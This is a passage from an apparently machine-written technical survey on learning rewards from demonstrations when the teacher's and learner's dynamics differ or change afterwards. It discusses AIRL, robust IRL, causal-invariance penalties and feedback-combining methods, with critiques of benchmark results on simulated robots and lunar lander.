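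A further experiment on the hopper tested whether the artificial trajectories explain the improvement. With 1,000 demonstrations, DAC scored 2,007, the new reward without artificial trajectories scored 2,695, and the full method scored 2,799, so most of the gain over DAC came from the new reward. But AIRL scored 2,744 using single next states and ten times as many training steps, so averaging over next states may mainly reduce training time on the hopper. Averaging may matter more when demonstrations are scarce, since AIRL stayed far behind on the walker with 10 or 100 demonstrations despite the extra steps.

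Zhan and colleagues conclude that their method recovers the reward more closely, but their evidence is the policies' scores, and a policy can score well even if the learned reward is poor. Gleave and Toyer mention, for example, that in Hopper a fixed positive reward for every step until the robot falls can be enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour.

### Caution, and rewards that contain the dynamics

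These methods assume that the teacher cares only about the average return. A cautious teacher might refuse a leap that is better than a step on average, because it risks a fall, and the learner would then undervalue leaping. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this by comparing the whole distribution of returns. They look for a reward under which the teacher's return is no more likely than the learner's to be below any given threshold. In the main experiments, they then train the policy to improve the worst 5% of its returns. They include MuJoCo tasks, but they mainly aim to recover randomness in the reward itself, not to handle noise in the robot's movements.

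Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also build the dynamics into the reward, but they learn from comparisons. Their network learns to predict a compressed description of the next state from every movement the robot makes, and the reward uses the same internal features. With 50 comparisons, adding this to an existing method, PEBBLE, raised a simulated walker's score from 21% to 66% of an oracle policy's, and a four-legged robot's from 38% to 83%. With a different base method, the walker improved only from 51% to 58%, and a running cheetah didn't improve at all. They varied the teacher's labelling errors but not the noise in the movements, so they showed that encoding the dynamics can save labels, not that it helps with random transitions.

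Building the dynamics into a reward could be a disadvantage when the dynamics change. Zhan and colleagues trained and tested under the same noise, so their scores don't show whether the learned reward would work with a heavier robot, for example. The φ terms have the same form as the ones Skalse and Abate studied, so they are guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if the researcher recalculates the average for the new dynamics. A retraining test would therefore have to use R alone or fit a new dynamics model first.

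## Can a learner allow for a teacher who acted under different physics?

A teacher who understands their own machine perfectly can still mislead a learner whose machine moves differently. If the learner knows the teacher's dynamics, it can use them to interpret the teacher's actions and then train a policy for its own machine. Most research covers the harder case, in which the learner knows only its own dynamics. Most methods for that case return a policy but no reward that could be reused in another environment.

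### When the learner can't follow the teacher

Suppose a running robot loses half its speed at every step, and full motor power then adds 2 units. Starting from rest, it reaches 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. Now suppose a robot twice as heavy, with the same motors, also loses half its speed at every step but gains only 1 unit. It reaches 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and never gets to 2.

In this example, the light robot is the teacher and the heavy robot is the learner. Many imitation methods train the learner to visit each state as often as the teacher does. That is impossible here because, after the start, the learner never moves at any of the teacher's speeds.

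The effect on a learned reward depends on the reward's form. Maximum causal entropy IRL raises the reward of states that the teacher visits more often than the learner, and lowers the reward of states that the learner visits more often. If each speed has its own reward, the reward for a speed of 3 rises forever without changing what the heavy robot does. The learner also gets no reason to prefer 1.75 to 1, since the teacher never runs at either speed. If the reward is instead a single weight multiplied by speed, the weight also rises forever, but the heavy robot learns to run at full power, which is the right policy if the teacher wanted speed.

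### Two environments and a bound on the loss

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a version of this problem with two environments that differ only in their dynamics. The teacher acts optimally in one, and the learner trains in the other, where the researchers also score it by the true reward. The learner receives only a record of how often the teacher visits each state, with later visits counting less. It does not know the teacher's dynamics.

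The reward in this setting depends only on the state. Viano and colleagues argue that a learner shouldn't try to recover a reward for actions, because how good an action is depends on the dynamics. A state-only reward is reasonable for most of a walking or landing task, but it excludes penalties for actions, such as lunar lander's fuel penalty.

They also give a test for whether the learner can match the teacher's visits at all, which checks whether a set of linear equations has a solution. The equations allow negative probabilities, so a task can pass the test even though no real policy can match the teacher. For example, suppose the teacher always reaches a goal, while the learner reaches it 60% of the time with the first action and 40% with the second. The equations then have a solution in which the learner takes the first action with probability 3 and the second with probability −2.

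Their main theorem compares the learner's policy with the one that the same algorithm would have produced if the teacher had demonstrated in the learner's environment. The difference in return is at most

γ R d / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest absolute reward in one step, and the distance d measures the mismatch in the same way as Hong and colleagues' Δ. With R = 1 and a discount of 0.99, every return lies between −100 and 100, so two policies can't differ by more than 200. The bound drops below 200 only if d is less than about 0.02. Like Δ, d is 2 for any two deterministic robots that differ at all, so the bound is uninformative for them.

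An example from Viano and colleagues shows how the loss arises. The teacher can head for a goal or step into a pit, which are worth 1 and −1 respectively at every later step. The teacher's ground is slippery, so heading for the goal ends in the pit, say, 10% of the time, but on the learner's ground it always succeeds. The teacher always heads for the goal and gets there 90% of the time. The standard learner matches this by deliberately stepping into the pit 10% of the time.

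They describe the bound as tight, but the loss in this example is only 1 − γ times the bound, or a hundredth of it at a discount factor of 0.99. The example therefore shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but not that it can reach the bound.

### Training against an opponent

To prevent this, Viano and colleagues add an opponent during training. At each step, the learner's policy chooses the action with probability α, and the opponent takes over with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move. The learner then repeats three steps:

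1. Work out how often this mixture of policy and opponent visits each state.
2. Raise the reward of states that the teacher visits more often than the mixture, and lower the others.
3. Find the best policy and the worst opponent under the new reward.

At the end, the policy acts without the opponent. Setting α to 1 gives the standard algorithm.

In the example, the right α is 0.9. The opponent then steps into the pit on 10% of attempts, which accounts for all the teacher's falls. The policy itself can therefore always head for the goal, which removes the loss completely.

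But the standard algorithm's reward also ranked the goal above the pit, so a policy trained only to maximise that reward would head for the goal every time too. The loss came from the deliberately random policy that the standard algorithm returns along with the reward. In this example, then, the opponent corrects the policy and leaves the ranking of the two states unchanged.

The opponent can account for a teacher who did worse than the learner could, but not for one who did better. It also chooses from the learner's own actions, so it can't get the heavy robot to a speed of 3.

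Viano and colleagues tested the method on five grid worlds. Four had a separate reward for each square. In the fifth, the reward depended on nearby coloured objects, and the learner represented it with a neural network. The agent moves in four directions, and the noise level is the chance that a move sends it to a random square. The teacher's noise ranged from 0 to 20%, and the learner's was 0, 5% or 10%. They tried α at 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95. Their rule of thumb is that 1 − α should be about half of d. On these grids, half of d is roughly the difference between the two noise levels, so an α of 0.8 suits a difference of 20 percentage points and 0.95 suits a difference of 5.

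The standard algorithm's score fell as the teacher's noise rose above the learner's. The robust version's score was much steadier and stayed closer to that of an oracle policy. It did slightly worse than the standard version in some settings where the learner's grid was noisy and the teacher's had little noise. Viano and colleagues attribute this to the excessive caution of robust training. One would also expect it from a method that can allow only for a teacher with less favorable transitions than the learner's.

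These results use the best α for the comparison, which a researcher could identify only by scoring policies with the true reward. When 1 − α was too small, the score fell as the mismatch grew, much as it did for the standard algorithm, while setting it too large lowered the score slightly. A rough estimate of the teacher's dynamics would be enough to choose a sensible value.

The algorithm fits a reward while learning a policy but returns the policy, and Viano and colleagues evaluated only policies. They didn't train a new policy on the fitted reward, so the experiments don't show whether the opponent makes that reward more reusable.

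### The same idea on simulated robots

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022) extended the opponent to continuous control in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*. They started from GAILfO, a form of GAIL whose discriminator compares pairs of consecutive states and so doesn't need the teacher's actions.

They also reversed the test, training the policy in an altered simulator and scoring it in the teacher's environment. An engineer faces the same situation when they have recordings of a real robot but only an imperfect simulation to train in.

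The five MuJoCo tasks were Half Cheetah, Walker, Hopper, Swimmer and Inverted Double Pendulum, in which a cart balances two linked poles. The teacher used the default physics and supplied ten demonstrations. The learner's simulator had 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the default mass, or the same multiples of the default joint friction. Each policy trained for about 3 million steps, with three runs per setting. The researchers scaled the scores so that a random policy scores 0 and the teacher scores 1.

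With the best α for each setting, the robust version beat standard GAILfO in 36 of 40 settings, which covered all five robots under changed mass and the half cheetah, walker and hopper under changed friction. The exceptions were the hopper at 0.5 and 0.75 times the default friction, and the swimmer at 0.5 and 0.75 times the default mass. The best values of α lay between 0.9 and 0.999, so the opponent acted much less often than on the grids. At 0.97, for example, it controls about 30 steps in 1,000.

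This count favours the robust version because it could be tried with seven values of α, while the standard algorithm had only one version. The robust version also won on all five robots when the simulator was unaltered, so part of its advantage does not come from handling a mismatch. For the unaltered half cheetah, the best α was 0.999 in the friction experiment and 0.98 in the mass experiment, although both used the same physics. With three runs per setting, the choice of α may partly reflect chance. To check for this in a separate navigation task, Viano and colleagues repeated the chosen settings with new random seeds, and the advantage remained.

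Choosing α also required trying each finished policy once in the teacher's environment. This takes far less time in that environment than training from scratch, but it still requires a way to score the result.

The method returns only a policy. The discriminator's output serves as a reward during training, but it changes along with the policy, and the discriminator can easily tell the two robots apart when their dynamics differ. In the speed example, a jump from 0 to 2 always comes from the light robot, whatever either robot is trying to do.

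Villin and colleagues have direct evidence that rewards of this kind transfer poorly to new dynamics. Using their more uneven collection of dynamics, they took the reward learned by ordinary GAIL, which does see actions, and trained new policies on it in 1,000 unseen environments. The worst shortfall was 96.06, compared with 24.36 for IRL that also learned from a single environment.

### Matching states, filtering demonstrations and correcting with classifiers

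Dropping the teacher's actions is the most common response to a mismatch. *Learning from Observation*, a survey of the field by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a slow robot that can't learn from a fast one by copying its actions. The survey notes that even two robots of the same make can differ because of a mechanical fault, a low battery or a heavier load.

Matching states alone is not always enough, as the speed example showed, and matching pairs of consecutive states is stricter. If the heavy robot accelerated slowly but eventually reached the teacher's top speed, it could match the speeds at which the teacher spends most of its time, but not the teacher's rapid increases in speed at the start. According to Burnwal and colleagues, methods for teachers with different dynamics therefore match how often the teacher visits each state, without requiring the learner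 to follow the exact sequence.

*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) proposes training an intermediate policy, called the advisor, in the learner's own environment. The learner then imitates the advisor instead of the original teacher, and it can make every movement the advisor makes. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, also add an intermediate step, which splits the matching problem into two parts that their algorithm solves in turn. They found the algorithm particularly effective when the dynamics differed, while standard imitation methods got worse. Both approaches produce policies.

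Another option is to ignore demonstrations that the learner can't follow. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, use a separate learning task to estimate how feasible each demonstration is for the learner. The learner then focuses on informative demonstrations and disregards those that are far from feasible. This method also returns a policy, but a researcher could pass the remaining demonstrations to a reward-learning algorithm.

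Filtering could introduce a new error. Suppose the light robot usually runs at a speed of nearly 4 but slows to 1.5 near obstacles. A filter for the heavy robot would keep mainly the slow sections, and a learner trained only on those might infer that the teacher prefers to run slowly. To prevent this, the filter would have to record why it removed the rest.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) lets the policy decide during deployment to stop when it can't rely on what it learned. The learner gets the teacher's states and actions from the training environment, but only states from the new one. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and it should perform as well as the teacher whenever it acts in the new one. This is useful for safety, but again there is no reward to reuse.

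Classifiers offer a way to correct a reward for the difference between two environments. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, build on an earlier method called DARC. It trains one classifier to guess from a state and action which environment they came from, and a second that also sees the next state. Comparing the two reveals how much the movement itself gives away, and this yields a correction to the reward:

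log P_target(s′ | s, a) − log P_training(s′ | s, a)

If a leap succeeds half the time in the training environment but only 10% of the time in the target environment, the correction for a successful leap is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6 points. The policy therefore learns to avoid movements that work only in training.

The corrected policy behaves in the training environment as a good policy would in the target environment. Its score usually falls in the target environment, where the same actions have different effects. Guo and colleagues therefore train a second policy to reproduce the first one's sequence of states under the target dynamics. They tested this on Half Cheetah, Ant, Walker2d and Reacher (a simulated arm), with changed gravity or density, or with one action frozen at zero in the training environment. The second policy outperformed the first, using one step in the target environment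 for every 100 in training.

This is not reward learning, because the true reward is available in the training environment throughout. A researcher could apply the same correction to a learned reward, but would have to remove it before using that reward anywhere else, because the correction describes the difference between two particular environments, not what the teacher wants.

### A cheetah with half a torso

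*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) shows how hard a change of body can still be. Its method uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the learner's pattern of states would have to move to match the teacher's. This distance can guide a learner even when the two patterns don't overlap. In the speed example, 1.75 is closer to 4 than 1 is, so running faster counts as progress.

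Ordinary distances can mislead, because two positions on opposite sides of a wall can be close together but hard to travel between. The method therefore first uses 10,000 random movements to learn a map where the distance between two states reflects how easily the robot can get from one to the other. The learner then trains for a million steps using a single demonstration that doesn't include the actions taken.

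With matching dynamics, this method scored 90.40 on Half Cheetah, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert. The demonstration itself scored 88.42. When Yang and colleagues took the demonstration from a cheetah with a torso half as long, the method's score fell to 24.31.

The paper calls the method robust to mismatched dynamics, but the method lost almost three quarters of its score. It beat two older methods, which scored 2.47 and 0, but its lead over a third, SMODICE (23.2), is far smaller than the variation between runs.

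It did better with noise in the learner's actions, which can range from −1 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowered the average score over four robots only from 95.77 to 92.32. At 0.5 the average was 46.17, though the hopper still scored 107.93, while the ant scored −12.94.

*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026) also uses a single demonstration without actions, but its learner doesn't practise in the environment. The learner trains on a fixed set of unlabelled recordings of expert and poor behaviour, and the method rewards each stretch of movement for its similarity to stretches of the teacher's. The method is meant for recordings that contain little behaviour like the teacher's, and it matched or outperformed earlier offline methods on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks. If the teacher had a different body,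 the learner's recordings might also contain few movements like the teacher's.

Both methods construct a reward to train a policy that imitates the teacher. Yang and colleagues' reward changes throughout training, while Qu and colleagues' reward stays fixed and so could be reused. But Qu and colleagues' reward measures resemblance to the teacher's movements, and a robot with a different body might need to move differently to run equally fast.

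### When the learner knows the teacher's dynamics

A learner that knows the teacher's dynamics can infer the teacher's reward instead of matching its behaviour. In the speed example, the light robot always uses full power, which makes sense if speed is valuable, so the learner would train the heavy robot to go as fast as it can. The inferred reward can be reused, though, as usual, several rewards may explain the teacher's behaviour.

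Villin and colleagues' method interprets each demonstration under the dynamics in which the teacher gave it, and collects the next one in the environment expected to reveal the most about the reward. In a test with 100 mazes of 49 squares each, a version that chose mazes this way from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100.

It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A teacher who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that they have no preference among the other squares. Demonstrations under unhelpful physics can be valuable, as long as the learner knows what the physics was.

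For a real robot, someone would first have to estimate the teacher's dynamics, and the estimate would contain errors. Viano and colleagues suggest combining such an estimate with their opponent, which would then only have to account for the remaining mismatch.

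## Does a reward learned in calm conditions still work when the dynamics change?

Even if the teacher and learner share the same physics and both understand it, conditions can change after learning ends. A lander that learned its goal in still air may later have to land in wind. The retraining test from the first section measures how well the learned reward works after such a change. The experimenter freezes the reward, discards the policy trained alongside it, and changes the dynamics. The experimenter then trains a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward, without demonstrations, and compares its true reward with an oracle policy's.

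Retraining a policy on the frozen reward in the nominal environment is also a useful check. If that policy fails too, the change in dynamics isn't the cause.

### Why a frozen reward can mislead

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL and ran the version of this test that later papers copy. AIRL's discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the teacher with the same formula as Zhan and colleagues' method, D = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), where π is the learner's policy. In the simplest version, f is a neural network that takes only the state and action as input. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. Once the policy behaves like the teacher, even the best possible discriminator cannot distinguish their actions, so D is ½ for every action and f equals the log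 probability of the teacher taking that action.

For the pilot from the first section who fires the main engine 88% of the time, f is about −0.13 for firing and −2.13 for waiting. The gap of 2 is the true difference in expected return between the two actions. In general, f becomes the action's *advantage*, its value minus the overall value of the state.

In the training environment, the advantage is a convenient reward because it is highest for the best action at every step, so the policy hardly needs to plan ahead. But the best action depends on the dynamics. Suppose a wall separates the robot from its goal and the only gap is on the left, so going left has a high advantage. If the gap is moved to the right, the frozen reward is still high for going left, and a new policy trained on it goes left, where the wall is now closed.

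### The case for a reward that sees only the state

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

Only g counts as the learned reward. Its input is the state but not the action, so it can't simply reward going left. The h terms can absorb information about which states lead to the goal under the old dynamics, and the experimenter drops them before retraining. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, g should match the true reward up to a constant, and h should match each state's value up to a constant.

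This works because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in deterministic dynamics can differ only by a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and perhaps a constant, where Φ is a function of the state. If both rewards depend only on the state, this term can't depend on the action. So if two actions lead from the same state to A and B, Φ must be equal at A and B. Fu and colleagues call such states linked. If chains of links connect every state in the task, Φ is the same everywhere and the two rewards differ only by a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the conclusion that AIRL identifies a state-only reward up to a constant.

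The argument has three weak points. One is that a state-only reward cannot represent penalties on actions, such as the lander's fuel penalty. The lander's reward for getting closer to the pad is less of a problem because it is the change in S, which has nearly the same form as the h terms.

Fu and colleagues state their theorem for random dynamics too, but their definition of linked states is too weak for that case. Suppose a task has three rooms, and every action leads to each room with equal probability. All the rooms are linked, but no action is ever better than another, so we can't tell from the teacher's behaviour which room they prefer. If the dynamics then change so that actions do matter, the learned reward could favour any room. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-examines the condition on the dynamics using algebra. It also studies how well these rewards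 work with different methods of training the policy, and proposes a hybrid framework for transferring them.

The unknown constant can also matter, but only when attempts differ in length, as they do in lunar lander, where a flight can end early. Suppose the learned reward is too high by 0.5 at every step. A lander that touches down after 200 steps gains 100 points from this error, while one that hovers until the 1,000-step limit gains 500. The extra 400 points exceed the 100 points for landing plus the largest possible fuel penalty for hovering, so a policy trained on this reward would learn not to land.

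### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and four actions. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy retrained on it under new dynamics was optimal. When the reward could also depend on the action, it came to reflect the old dynamics, and the retrained policy did only slightly better than random choices.

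Their maze test resembles the example above. A point has to go around the left side of a wall during training and around the right side afterwards. State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently produced policies that reached the goal. Rewards that took actions as input encouraged the old route, which was now blocked. A policy trained with the imitation method GAIL failed for the same reason.

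In the other test, the teacher is a healthy four-legged ant that runs forwards. The experimenter then shrinks and disables its two front legs. To move well, the ant now has to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, a gait that appears in none of the demonstrations. State-only AIRL learned this gait and scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with −58.8 for the copied GAIL policy and 315.5 for the oracle policy. Fu and colleagues describe behaviour in their transfer tests as optimal or near-optimal, but on the ant AIRL reached only about 41% of the oracle's score.

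*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reuses both tests, and several later papers compare their methods on the ant. *f-IRL* (2020) adjusts a reward until the learner visits each state about as often as the teacher does. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022), by Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, proposes ML-IRL, which searches for the reward that makes the teacher's actions most probable. ML-IRL alternates one small improvement to the policy with one small change to the reward, whereas earlier methods of this kind fully trained a policy for each candidate reward.

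Zeng and colleagues also tested IQ-Learn, which saves time by learning only a Q function and deriving the reward from it afterwards. They expected this reward to transfer poorly because a Q function depends on the dynamics.

| Method | Who reports it | Score on the disabled ant | Share of the oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, copied policy | Fu and colleagues | −58.8 | below zero |
| IQ-Learn | Zeng and colleagues | −1.0 | below zero |
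| AIRL, state-only | Fu and colleagues | 130.3 | 41% |
| f-IRL | Zeng and colleagues | 156.5 | 49% |
| ML-IRL, state-only | Zeng and colleagues | 187.7 | 59% |
| f-IRL, best run | *f-IRL* | 232.5 | 74% |

The ranking of the methods is less certain than it looks in the table. Both later papers list AIRL at exactly 130.3, so they almost certainly copied the figure from Fu and colleagues instead of rerunning AIRL. *f-IRL* compares that figure, which is an average, with its own best run. The GAIL score it lists for the ant, −29.9, is the one Fu and colleagues report for the maze.

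A damaged ant learned to move with rewards from the three state-only methods, but not with the reward derived from a Q function. Even the best run fell far short of the oracle.

Zeng and colleagues also had each method learn its reward on the disabled ant from the healthy ant's demonstrations, which is the mismatch between teacher and learner described in the previous section. ML-IRL scored 221.5 and f-IRL 188.9, each about 30 points higher than with a frozen reward. The healthy ant never crawls on two legs, so a reward learned from it may be unreliable for that gait. A reward that keeps adjusting while the new policy trains can correct some of these errors.

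Learning a reward from states alone can lower scores in the original environment. On the unaltered half cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with one that also used actions. ML-IRL scored 4,473 with a state-only reward and 4,087 with a state-action reward, so the effect probably depends on the algorithm.

Some transfer tests reveal little about the learned reward because they reuse the old policy without retraining it. *oIRL* (2020) learns several rewards, each with its own sub-policy, and tests them on an ant with legs twice as long and on one with a single shortened leg. On the second ant, AIRL scored 134.3, the best version of oIRL 167.1 and an oracle 335.4. Unlike the scores in the table, these come from trained policies moved directly to the new ants, so they mainly show how well the old policies work on a new body.

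### Penalising what the teachers disagree about

Ovinnikov and colleagues consider a different cause of failure. A reward learned from few demonstrations may reflect the demonstrators' habits as well as their goal. Suppose 90 recorded flights approach the pad from the left and ten from the right, and all of them slow down before landing. A learner that pools the flights will reward both slowing down and approaching from the left. If a strong wind later makes the left approach difficult, rewarding it will interfere with landing.

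Their *causal-invariance penalty* keeps the groups of demonstrations separate. The learner minimises

Σ [ Lₑ + λ (∂Lₑ/∂w)² ]

The sum runs over the groups e, and Lₑ measures how badly the reward explains group e. The factor w multiplies the whole reward and is fixed at 1. The derivative shows whether a slightly larger or smaller w would make the reward explain that group better, and λ sets how much weight this term gets.

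If the reward favours approaching from the left, a larger multiplier would fit the left-hand group better and a smaller one would fit the right-hand group better. Both derivatives are far from zero, which raises the penalty. A reward for slowing down can fit both groups with the same multiplier. With a large λ, the learner therefore tends to keep the part of the reward that the groups share. A reward that is zero everywhere also has zero penalty, so only the first term stops the learner from choosing it.

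In one of Ovinnikov and colleagues' grid examples, five groups of trajectories take different paths but all move to the right. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL rewarded the particular paths. A *smoothness penalty*, which stops the reward from changing sharply between similar inputs, gave a simpler reward but did not capture the general preference for moving right. The causal-invariance penalty recovered that preference.

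They also raise an objection to state-only rewards. If the reward doesn't depend on the action, differences between the teachers can affect which states get a high reward, because the learner can't identify which action led to a state. A state-only reward may therefore remove one dependence on the old dynamics while making the reward more likely to reflect the teachers' habits. They base this argument on a causal diagram and don't test it by comparing state-only rewards with rewards that also depend on the action.

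### Five robots with altered bodies

The main experiments used ten demonstrations for each of five MuJoCo robots. The demonstrations came from a trained policy, and the researchers varied them by adding random noise to the policy's action with probability 0.3 at each step. After learning a reward, they randomly altered the robots' body mass, joint range or motor command range, or the friction of the ground. They then trained new policies for a million steps, with five random seeds for each setting.

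The table shows the results for AIRL with altered mass. The last column is the score of the policy that gave the demonstrations.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Causal-invariance penalty | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| Half cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
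| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

The smoothness penalty scored slightly higher than the causal-invariance penalty on the hopper, and the two were almost level on the half cheetah. Both gaps are well within the variation between runs. On the walker, the causal-invariance penalty led by 774 points, but the scores with the smoothness penalty had a standard deviation of 1,586. The clearest difference was on the humanoid, where the reward learned with the smoothness penalty did much worse than the one learned with no penalty.

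The researchers also tried rewards from GAIL and from a version of maximum-entropy IRL for large tasks. Across all three methods, five robots and four kinds of change, the causal-invariance penalty had the highest average in 55 of 60 comparisons. This lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the penalty strength that performed best for each robot, and they tried four strengths of their own penalty but only two of the smoothness penalty. Someone who has to set the strength before encountering the wind or the new body can't choose it this way.

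The other tests suggest that something besides the altered mass caused the walker's −3. With AIRL's reward and no penalty, the walker scored between −4 and 0 whichever property changed, and the hopper never scored above 150. These uniform failures suggest that the rewards couldn't train a new policy from scratch under any physics. By the end of AIRL's training, the policy behaves much like the teacher, so the discriminator is trained mostly on skilled movement. A new policy starts by falling over, and the reward for different ways of falling may be almost arbitrary. The penalties may have helped mainly by making the reward usable for a new policy.

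The humanoid results are better evidence that the dynamics matter. Without a penalty, the humanoid scored around 4,500 when its mass or the friction changed, 3,261 with altered joints and only 357 with altered motor ranges, so the same kind of reward could train it under some physics but not others. The causal-invariance penalty removed much of that difference, raising the score with altered motor ranges to 2,731.

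These results don't show how close the learned rewards are to the true one. The teacher's score comes from the unaltered robot, and Ovinnikov and colleagues do not report the score of an oracle policy, one trained on the true reward, for the altered robots. The retrained walker beat its teacher, but an oracle policy might have done better.

### The lander in altered gravity and wind

Ovinnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on lunar lander, again with AIRL and ten demonstrations. They altered gravity, wind power and turbulence, one at a time. With the strongest causal-invariance penalty they tried, λ = 100, the new policies learned faster and scored considerably higher than with the smoothness penalty or no penalty.

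The random changes were probably mild. They had a magnitude of 1 for gravity and wind power, and 0.5 for turbulence. If these are in the game's own units, the change in gravity is about a tenth of its default value, and the lander has to lean only one degree to counter the wind. A reward that fails in wind this light would probably fail in calm air too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a lander can learn from the reward the penalty produces, but weak evidence that it could do so in strong wind.

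### Learning from four kinds of feedback

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, tested much stronger winds. Their method learns a single reward from up to four kinds of feedback. For each kind, a formula gives the probability of the teacher's response under any candidate reward:

- For **demonstrations**, it is the Boltzmann formula applied to Q values.
- For **comparisons**, it is the same formula applied to the returns of two recordings.
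- For **ratings**, the return plus some random error falls between two thresholds. With thresholds at 0 and 2 on a three-level scale, a recording with a return of 3 has a 73% chance of the top rating, 22% of the middle one and 5% of the lowest.
- For **stops**, the teacher interrupts an attempt when the pilot's recent mistakes add up. If the pilot has just made its first mistake, which costs 0.5 points of expected return, a teacher with a sensitivity of 1 stops the flight with a probability of 39%.

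One neural network predicts the mean and uncertainty of the reward for each state and action. A second network estimates Q, which the formulas for demonstrations and stops require. Training maximizes the probability of all the feedback, while another term keeps the reward close to Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) in the recorded steps. Since every kind of feedback contributes a probability, nobody has to decide how much a demonstration should count relative to a comparison. However, the learner still has to assume or estimate how reliable the teacher is at giving each kind of feedback.

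In this design, the old dynamics can affect the reward in two ways. First, demonstrations and stops depend on Q, which depends on those dynamics, while comparisons and ratings depend only on the recorded returns. Second, the lander's reward takes the action as an input, which Fu and colleagues advise against for transfer.

For the lander, the feedback consisted of 32 demonstrations, 256 comparisons, 256 ratings and 256 stops, all simulated in the nominal environment. The researchers then froze the reward and retrained policies while increasing gravity from −10 to −12 and wind power from 0 to 25 together. At the highest settings, the wind peaks at about 40% of the craft's weight, and the craft has to lean about 22 degrees to hold still. Each result is the average of ten runs.

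Behaviour cloning deteriorated severely as the conditions worsened. Policies retrained on a reward learned from all four kinds of feedback, or from demonstrations alone, did much better. This is the strongest published evidence that a reward learned for the lander can still work in weather that makes a copied policy fail. It also shows that a reward that depends on actions can transfer, at least when the change is gradual. Firing the main engine during a fast descent is still usually right in stronger wind, whereas the old action leads to a dead end in the altered maze.

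Unlike the cloned policy, the others trained in the wind, so they should have had some advantage if the learned reward was at all sensible. Gravity and wind also changed together, so the test can't show which was harder to handle. Scores are scaled so that, in calm air, a random policy gets 0 and one trained on the true reward gets 100. A lower score in wind may therefore reflect a harder task as well as a worse reward.

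On the lander without wind, combining all four kinds of feedback worked less well than using demonstrations alone. The combination scored 93.5 and demonstrations alone scored 115.7, even though the combination included the same number of demonstrations and 768 other pieces of feedback. Comparisons alone scored 47.5, ratings 56.6 and stops 69.3. The recordings for these three lasted 32 steps, about two thirds of a second of flight, which is too short to show a whole landing.

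A second experiment, with 256 pieces of feedback in total, used a search to find the best mixture for the combined learner. The learner then scored 112.4, close to the score from demonstrations alone. The right mixture can evidently avoid most of the loss in score, but finding it required many trial runs.

The combination was more useful in grid tasks. When Baur and colleagues made the simulated comparisons, ratings or stops less reliable than the learner assumed, the combined reward kept at least 90% of its usual score. When they did the same to the demonstrations, it kept only 38% on one grid and 50% on another. Demonstrations were the best source for the lander, but unreliable demonstrations did the most damage in the grid tasks. Baur and colleagues did not test a teacher who misjudges the wind.

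### Choosing the wind while learning

The lander and robot experiments so far all learn a reward in one environment and rely on it transferring to others. *CRED* instead changes the wind while learning how a teacher weighs a lander's vertical speed against its horizontal position. In calm air, a pilot who cares mostly about position and one who cares mostly about speed may fly almost identically. In a strong crosswind, holding position takes a large lean and a lot of thrust, which makes the descent harder to control, so the two pilots are more likely to fly differently. When they do, the teacher's choice between their flights shows whether position or speed matters more to the teacher.

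Before each question, the learner has a range of weights that it still considers plausible. It chooses the next comparison as follows:

1. Pick a wind power between 1 and 20.
2. Draw several very different sets of weights from the plausible range.
3. Train a policy for each set in that wind and record a flight.
4. Find the pair of flights for which the teacher's answer would reduce the learner's uncertainty most.
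5. Repeat with other winds, using earlier results to guess which are promising, and show the teacher the best pair found.

*CRED* reports results for ten simulated teachers with different preferences. On the lander, the correlation between the learned and true rewards exceeded 0.95 within four rounds of this procedure and ended at 0.998. A version that kept the environment fixed learned more slowly or less accurately. Versions that drew winds at random also did worse, so varying the wind does not by itself explain the result. In a separate study with a robot arm and a delivery robot, but not the lander, 25 participants found CRED's comparisons easier to answer than those of two other methods.

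The lander problem is very easy, however, because the reward has only two weights and only their ratio matters. If the two features vary equally and independently, a correlation of 0.998 means that the learned weights point within about four degrees of the true ones. CRED's lander test also ends with this correlation, without freezing the reward and training a lander on it in a wind that the learner never used.

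### Several winds, or one wind and a penalty?

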